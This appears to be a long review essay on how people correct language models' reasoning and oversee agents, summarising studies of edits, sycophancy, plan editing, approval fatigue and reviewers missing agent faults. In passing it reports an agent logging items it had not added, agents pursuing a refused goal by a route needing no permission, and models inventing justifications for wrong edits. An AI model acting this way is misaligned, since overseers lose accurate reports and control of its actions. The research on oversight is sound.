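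The overseer of the knee model can check each of ten listed concepts, but a chain of reasoning also has no fixed list of the steps it should contain, so a reader may not notice that one is missing. If she replaces a step, she writes free text, which can be wrong in any number of ways, and one wrong step in a long chain can be enough to make the answer wrong.

The written reasoning may not produce the answer, because the question is still in the model's input and the model could work out the area again from that. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the computation behind their answers, and in which conclusions often stayed the same when researchers disrupted the reasoning. Editing a summary of the reasoning also doesn't change the original, and companies tend to show users what looks like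 a summary, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out.

### Three ways to correct a step

The overseer can edit the text in place, changing the width from 14 feet to 12 and deleting whatever depends on it. The model then continues from the edited text, without the mistake in its context. Or she can reply that the width is 12 feet, and the model writes a new solution with both the old one and her message in its context.

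The third way is to interrupt the model while it is still reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) does this by inserting the user's update into the unfinished reasoning. One version then adds sentences, written as if by the model, confirming that the update came from the user.

Editing requires the most work from the overseer, because she has to find the faulty step, know what should replace it and work out which later steps to delete. A reply can be as vague as "are you sure?". An interruption prevents the model from building on a mistake, but only if someone spots the mistake while the model is writing.

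### Whether models take up right corrections

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, compared edits with replies on maths, science, coding and logic problems, using five open models. No person made the corrections. For most of the tasks, GPT-5-mini received the right answer and commented on the earliest serious error without revealing the answer. For the editing condition, GPT-5-mini also turned the comment into an edit and deleted the text that depended on the error.

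The table shows the share of problems solved after nine rounds of feedback. In the third condition, the model received the edited solution as a message, and the whole earlier conversation stayed in its context.

| Problems and model | No feedback | Replies | Edited text sent as a reply | Edits in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Maths, Gemma | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
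| Science, Qwen | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Science, Gemma | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On the science questions, most of the advantage came from giving the model corrected text instead of a comment. For Qwen on maths, it came entirely from removing the old conversation. These figures are cumulative, so a problem that the model solved in one round and got wrong in the next presumably still counts as solved.

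The edits were often poor. On maths with Gemma, only 40.6% were appropriate. The others usually failed because GPT-5-mini had repaired the error incompletely or left in text that depended on it. Choi and colleagues expect real experts to make cleaner edits, which is plausible, but real experts usually wouldn't have the answer in front of them.

The logic puzzles show more of what happens inside a solution, because each cell in a puzzle's grid is either right or wrong. In each round of feedback, a solver program named up to four wrong cells and gave the right value for each. With replies, the models kept more than 90% of the cells they already had right, so the damage rate for judgements was below 10%. But as the conversation grew, they adopted fewer of the values they were given, and they eventually fixed less than a tenth of the wrong cells that the program hadn't mentioned. With edits in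 place, they adopted more of the given values in later rounds than they did with replies, and fixed more of the unmentioned cells throughout, though they sometimes overwrote corrected cells.

*Deep Interaction* also compares edits with replies, but its edits work less directly. Software puts the edited passage in bold, hides the numbers in the steps before it and deletes most of what follows. Another language model condenses the result into a prompt, and the original model starts again from the question. The researchers hide the numbers because a model that sees nearly the same text as before tends to repeat the same mistake.

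The model solved 54.2% of a set of hard maths and science problems unaided. One round of replies raised this to 65.2%, and one round of edits raised it to 74.9%. After four rounds, it reached 80.4% with replies and 86.7% with edits. The paper's headline gain of over 25% is relative. Smaller models gained less from editing.

A program with access to worked solutions made most of these corrections. To check whether the program was a fair stand-in for people, the researchers had students correct the model on 200 problems that it had failed. Within four rounds, the students' corrections led the model to the right answer on 172 problems, and the program's on 150. The program's running totals were exactly 0, 50, 100 and 150, which suggests that the researchers picked the problems by how many rounds the program had needed. If so, these results are weak evidence of how students and the program would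 compare on other problems.

Replies can also work well, especially when the model couldn't have found the error alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to plant errors in good responses, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. The same model wrote feedback at three levels of detail: how to fix the error, what the error was, or only that the response was wrong. A second set of cases used real users' complaints from conversations. The table shows how often a revision dealt with the problem.

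| Errors and revising model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Another language model judged whether each revision had worked. Its judgements agreed well with people's on the planted errors but only weakly on the real complaints, so the figures in the last two rows are rough.

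The judge was much worse at choosing between two revisions. When the larger model fixed a planted error with feedback but not without it, the judge preferred the fixed version 54.6% of the time, and on real complaints it preferred the fixed version 34% of the time. A developer who relied on this kind of judge to evaluate user corrections could easily conclude that they weren't worth having.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, November 2026) describes a way to interrupt a model with no person watching. A program picks out each equation as the model writes it and calculates both sides. If they differ, the program stops the model, deletes anything after the faulty line and inserts a remark in the model's own voice, with the two values and a statement that the model will redo the step. The model then has to correct the error itself.

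The researchers ran three open models five times on each of 2,700 maths problems. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the largest model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the middle one and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the smallest. The whole gain came from solutions with an equation that failed the check, where accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points. The largest model gained most on problems it solved only some of the time, which makes sense if the interruptions help it avoid slips but teach it nothing new.

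Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, and the solutions became only 6% to 7% longer. But the program checks each equation in isolation, so it would detect "8 × 18 = 168" in the patio problem but not an error like using 9 slabs instead of 8 because the model misread the question.

### What wrong corrections do

In all four of these studies, the feedback was meant to be right. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead tampered with the reasoning of nine open models on maths, science and logic problems. They cut off each model's own reasoning at one of five points, changed it in one of seven ways and let the model continue from there eight times. Some changes added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of unrelated reasoning.

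The models nearly always recovered, meaning that most of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Two of the strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. The smallest model was the least robust, and early changes did more harm than late ones. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer.

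The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After a false statement about two-digit numbers, for example, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the question. About 15% of sentences in unchanged reasoning expressed doubt. The share jumped after a change to the reasoning and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Rewording the reasoning without changing its content reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the errors did. The reworded text contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, often stopping early. An overseer who removes a model's hesitations while fixing a step could therefore reduce its accuracy, even if the rewording changes none of its judgements.

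The recovery rates probably overstate how well models recover in general, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and a model that can solve a problem is equipped to recognise a wrong step in it. The results may also bear on correct edits. If a false step doesn't change the answer, the written steps have low carry-through, and a model that doubts a false step might also doubt a true one that contradicts its own mistaken view, though the experiment didn't test this. The way a correction is presented may matter too. *Deep Interaction*, where the edit appears in bold as the user's own, warns that a model may faithfully follow a wrong edit and invent a justification for it.

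Wrong corrections in a reply bring in *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured it with a scripted message that contained no information. After each multiple-choice answer, the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the answer was right. The model could then write a reply of limited length before answering again. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

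| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
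| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 points |

The Qwen models looked sycophantic with a short limit. With a long one, they damaged about as many right answers or somewhat more, but repaired far more wrong ones, so the same message improved their accuracy. Lee explains the overall effect with the break-even condition for repair and damage rates. OLMo-2's ratio of repairs to damage was 2.9, below the 3.3 needed to break even, so the formula gives a small loss, though one this size could be due to chance.

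The user in this experiment knew nothing, so the repairs came from the model thinking again. A person who challenges only the answers she has reason to doubt should do better. However, all four models were small, and even the long limit didn't make them reliable. With that limit, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

### When restoring the reasoning restores the answer

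Islam and colleagues tested how models respond when a user asserts a specific wrong answer. They gave five models questions about images and kept, for each model, the questions it answered correctly. Then they asked again, with the user stating the wrong answer outright, presenting it as a belief or a firm conviction, claiming authority, or saying that other people agreed. When the user's claim came with the question, the models adopted the wrong answer an average of 17% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Stating the wrong answer outright was the most effective form of pressure on nearly every model.

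The written reasoning usually went wrong along with the answer, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. To test for a causal link, Islam and colleagues took the questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the reasoning it had written under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written before the pressure, left the user's claim in place and asked the model for only a final answer. This was in effect an oracle correction of the whole chain. The experiment covered three models, because the others didn't accept inserted reasoning.

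On MathVision, a set of maths problems with diagrams, the models returned to the right answer 79.2% of the time. Two of them recovered in almost every case and the third in half. On PathVQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about medical images, the same correction led models back to the right answer only 31.4% of the time.

A likely explanation is that a maths answer follows from the steps, so a model given the right steps is unlikely to give another answer. On the medical images, the reasoning mostly describes what the model sees, and the models often gave in by changing that description or simply deferring to the user. Correcting the written steps has less effect if the decision doesn't depend on them.

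The maths result may overstate how much the reasoning influences the answer, because a complete solution usually states its answer and the models could have copied it. But they could also have copied the answer on many of the medical questions, and they mostly didn't. An overseer should therefore expect correcting a step in a derivation to have more effect than correcting a model's stated impression of an image.

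### Why both kinds of response need measuring together

A model that did whatever its user said would get a perfect score in a test of right corrections, and one that never changed its mind would get a perfect score in a test of wrong ones. Neither test alone shows whether an overseer would improve the model's answers. Suppose that a share $q$ of her corrections are right, that a right correction repairs a wrong answer with probability $u$, and that a wrong correction damages a right answer with probability $w$. The average gain per correction is

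$$qu - (1-q)w.$$

A compliant model might have $u = 0.95$ and $w = 0.6$, and a stubborn one $u = 0.6$ and $w = 0.1$. If 80% of the overseer's corrections are right, 100 corrections produce a net gain of 64 right answers with the compliant model and 46 with the stubborn one. If only half are right, the gains are about 18 and 25. The stubborn model is the better choice when the overseer is right less than about 59% of the time.

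Reducing sycophancy can also make a model worse at accepting help. Lee shifted Qwen3-4B's internal activity in a direction associated with keeping its answer. At one setting, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. This would have looked like a complete success on a test of sycophancy alone. But the model answered without any reasoning in this test, and Lee found that the two tendencies were easier to tell apart when models could reason before answering.

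A better model would change its answer only for good reasons. Lee tried to approximate this with a detector that predicted whether the model's answer was right, and strengthened the model's tendency to keep its answer only when the detector predicted that it was. This gained at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B, while a perfect detector would have gained 6.9. To choose which corrections to reject, a model has to detect when its own answer is right, and a machine that filters its owner's orders has the same difficulty.

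### What people gain from editing

People like being able to edit a model's reasoning, but we know little from experiments about whether they edit it well. Pang and colleagues had 16 people use Hippo, the editable tree of reasoning, and a plainer version with editable text. Participants asked for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who want to stay independent. On seven-point scales, Hippo scored higher for control (5.75 against 4.19), awareness of the assumptions in the reasoning (6.25 against 4.69) and confidence in the final decision (6.06 against 5.06).

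The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study couldn't measure whether the edits improved anything, and Pang and colleagues don't claim they did. The rise in confidence is therefore hard to interpret. Seven participants said they read Hippo's final response more cautiously than the plain version's, and seven said less cautiously. One of the less cautious participants said that after working on the reasoning, they trusted the response to reflect their feedback.

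Participants rarely changed the tree unprompted, but they all responded when Hippo paused to request information it couldn't have, such as details about their situation. This is a sensible use of editable reasoning, because it draws on people's private information and doesn't rely on them to find the model's mistakes.

Choi and colleagues also ran a small study in which 15 researchers refined a model's summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated editing above replying on every question, especially fatigue, because replies often made the model undo earlier fixes and they had to reread the whole text each time. They rated a mixture of the two highest. This study also relied on ratings, and nobody checked whether the summaries had become more accurate.

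### Whether readers find the faulty step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to each check ten worked solutions to school maths problems and identify the wrong step in any incorrect solution. Participants detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from. They took 65 seconds per problem with the text and 58 with the diagram.

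The layout of the reasoning therefore matters. But the participants were looking for mistakes in short solutions of four to seven steps, and 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained a mistake, whereas someone overseeing a good model would see mostly correct steps.

People are worse at spotting errors in reasoning that supports a conclusion they like. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgement each, with an image and a model's reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged 69.0% of reasoning chains that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the chains with no error. Missing steps were the most common fault in the reasoning that real models produced.

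A rough estimate assumes that readers rewrite every chain they flag, and that rewriting always repairs a faulty chain and always spoils a sound one. For missing steps, readers would then repair faulty chains at about 2.5 times the rate at which they spoiled sound ones, so their corrections would help overall only if fewer than 72% of the chains were sound. Real readers would spoil fewer sound chains than this, but they would also fail to repair some faulty ones.

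Readers who agreed with the verdict trusted the model more and found fewer errors. A confident tone also made them less likely to flag an error, though it didn't change their stated trust. Overseers who already agree with a model's conclusion may therefore be the ones who most need to check its reasoning.

Palod and colleagues studied people who couldn't check a model's answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

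| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full reasoning made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the paper's figures for it don't support the conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. But it didn't help people catch mistakes either, since they still accepted over half of the wrong answers. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when given arguments on both sides, though each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

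People's ratings of whether the reasoning was helpful were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they rated it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. An overseer in this position can't give the right correction, because she doesn't know what the step should say. She might do better to ask for a second argument, this one against the answer, or to have a program check the steps where it can.

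## Correcting the plans and actions of an agent

An agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as booking a flight or changing a file. Its user can edit its plan before it starts, and can approve, change or reject each action it proposes while it works. Errors can do more harm here than in a written answer, because some actions, such as payments, are hard to undo.

When a user replaces an agent's action, the software runs exactly what she entered, but when she edits a plan, the result still depends on how the agent turns that plan into actions. Similarly, a model's answer may or may not follow an edited chain of reasoning. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also set limits in advance, watch the agent as it works and review what it has finished.

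### From a faulty plan to a missing trade

In one task from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two main steps. The first is to log in to the account, and the second, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", lists both trades beneath it. The plan reads well, but this agent turns each main step into exactly one action, so it logs in, buys the 10,000 euros and stops without making the second trade.

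The user can prevent this by pressing "Split step" where the plan turns to selling dollars. The sale then becomes a third main step with its own action, and the agent can make both trades. Reviewing the actions would not help her, because the login and the purchase are both right, she can't correct an action that the agent never proposes, and the interface doesn't let her add a step once the agent has started.

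Although a tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step, only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both trades.

### Editing plans and reviewing actions

He and colleagues analysed the results of 248 people from an online recruitment platform, who each worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation. They assigned each person to one of four groups: edit the plan, review the actions, do both or do neither. People who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People who reviewed actions could approve each one, send feedback or enter a different action. Three of the six plans had faults. The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

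| Task | Original plan | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency trades | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
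| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

He et al. scored every plan from 1 to 5. The average scores did not differ significantly, but editing had opposite effects on different tasks. It raised the currency plan's score from 2.0 to 2.3 among people who only edited plans, and to 2.4 among those who also reviewed actions. It lowered the alarm plan's score from 5.0 to 4.3 and 4.8 in those groups, respectively, and slightly worsened the other two plans that were sound to begin with.

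The alarm task was simply to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, then move Thursday's to 8 in the evening. The agent's plan needed no changes, yet accuracy fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit only the plan. Accuracy was 94% among those who hadn't made the plan worse, so damaged plans account for nearly all of the loss. These figures imply that at least about a fifth of the group damaged a sound plan. The full damage may have been slightly greater, because He and colleagues had already excluded four people who each produced more than three poor plans.

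Some of these people may just have been tidying the plans. Participants pressed the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times, although only the TV repair plan had an extra step. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed.

The trip to Japan, by contrast, had a sound plan, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when executing it. Editing the plan couldn't prevent that. Reviewing the actions raised accuracy from 6% to 23%, the only clear improvement from action review on any task. Even then, more than three-quarters of the trips ended wrong, although the agent had asked the user to approve its choice.

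He and colleagues conclude that reviewing actions helps more consistently than editing plans. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one task, and on the alarm and flight tasks, accuracy was 6 to 7 points lower with action review than with no user involvement, though these differences could be due to chance.

### Trust and effort

Taking part in the agent's work didn't calibrate people's trust in its plans. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted a plan with a lower one. About 50% of answers were calibrated in every group, which is what someone would have scored by trusting all six original plans.

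The measure is somewhat unfair to participants. The credit card plan counted as faulty, but the agent completed that task 78% of the time without help, so trusting the plan was usually reasonable. Trust in the execution is a better test because He and colleagues compared it with the actual result. This trust was calibrated in 64% to 66% of cases, again with no significant difference between the groups.

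People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who reviewed actions reported more effort. Both groups were less confident about the stage they had worked on. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, since the agent failed nearly half of the tasks.

### What a stronger agent changes

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models used in 2026 agents. Even with a top-scoring plan, it completed only about two-thirds of the tasks, mostly because it entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A current agent would make many fewer of these errors. The rule of one action per step was specific to the study's software.

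The break-even condition suggests when an overseer's edits to a plan would help, though this is an inference that no experiment here has tested. On the currency task, editing the plan alone repaired about 10% of the final results. On the alarm task, it damaged about 21% of the results that would have been right. An overseer with those two rates would improve only an agent that is right less than about a third of the time. With the flight task's damage rate of about 6%, she would improve an agent that is right less than about 62% of the time. To break even on an agent that is right 95% of the time, she would need a repair rate 19 times her damage rate, which is far above any ratio in the study.

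Two things could change this calculation. A strong agent may notice that an edit contradicts the original request and ask about it, which would lower the damage rate. And when a strong agent does plan badly, it is more likely to be because it wasn't told something, for example that the user is keeping one of her savings accounts for a house deposit, and she can easily correct that. Routinely editing a strong agent's plans is therefore probably harmful on balance, but checking them for facts the agent lacks could still be well worth the time.

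### How people supervise agents at work

The largest set of field data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

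Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

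The explanation is plausible, but the data can't show how well this kind of supervision works. A user who has switched off approval can only stop a bad action by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if she were paying no more attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The figures don't include how many mistakes users missed or how often they interrupted an agent that was doing the right thing. Anthropic also sells the product. Finally, software is easier to test than most work.

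Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in only 5% the user had changed the requirements. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. People using the editable reasoning tree of Pang and colleagues likewise contributed mainly when the system asked.

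### Approval by habit

People stop reading permission prompts when they have to approve every action, so this arrangement is less careful than it sounds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among the company's users. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of trust in the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

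Users sometimes fail to correct an agent partly because its approval prompts leave out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of users' files and counts inadequate user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, and the user would have to open it and read it to find out what they are.

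Reviewers of finished code also seem to become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months.

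Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because the comments became rarer. But reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the study didn't measure whether it had. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better code wasn't the only reason.

### Whether reviewers find the fault

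An experiment can settle questions that field data can't, because the researchers know where the faults are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests didn't catch. One of these programs was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

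Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but they checked a risk specific to the task in only 40, produced evidence of the fault in 35 and recognised it in 30. Many of the other checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

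That is a repair rate of 39% for finished programs. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, such reviewers would help only if they broke fewer than about 2% of its correct programs.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come between the failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. Feedback looks more promising. After participants saw how their first three programs had really performed, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks, though practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain.

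People can miss an agent's errors even when they have the means to correct them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve any action that can't be reversed. In one task, they asked 12 employees of a technology company to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

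Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. They were also more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

### Reviewing some steps instead of all

If people can't attend to every action, it makes sense to ask them to check fewer. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when to ask for a check by comparing the time it takes with the time it is likely to save. An early mistake spoils every later step, so the later the user finds it, the more steps the agent has to repeat.

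Their simulated shopping task shows the trade-off. It has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent gets each step right with probability 0.875. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps is

$$1 - 0.875^4 \approx 0.41.$$

If the agent makes a mistake in the first four steps, a check after step 4 saves it from doing the last four steps based on that mistake and then repeating them, which takes 80 seconds. On average, the check saves about 33 seconds of the agent's time. If the agent were right 99% of the time at each step, the chance of an early mistake would be about 4% and the average saving about 3 seconds, probably less than the check would take. The method of Zhou and colleagues applies this reasoning to every possible set of checkpoints and picks the fastest.

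In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checks at the chosen points, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra checks. Almost all of the benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, which took about 29% less time, while tasks with late mistakes took 4.5% longer.

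This is good evidence that well-timed checks save time when people recognise the mistakes. However, the method assumes that they always do, and the simulated mistakes were fairly obvious, such as fetching a tomato instead of an onion. It wouldn't have helped the participants who looked at evidence of a hidden fault and didn't see what it meant.

Time is also the wrong measure when a mistake can't be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an approach in which the agent asks for approval only before consequential actions and otherwise finishes a unit of work, which the user then reviews as a whole. Such requests could be rare. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models are irreversible, although this estimate relies on the model's own classification. A user who sees far fewer prompts is more likely to read each one. She would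 still need to review the rest of the work, because most errors, like the missing currency trade, aren't obviously consequential.

Rejecting an action may not be enough to correct the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents look for another way to reach their goal when a user refuses permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, for instance because it would have exposed a password. But if she objected to the goal, the agent may still pursue it in a way that needs no permission, so she has to tell it what she objects to when she refuses.
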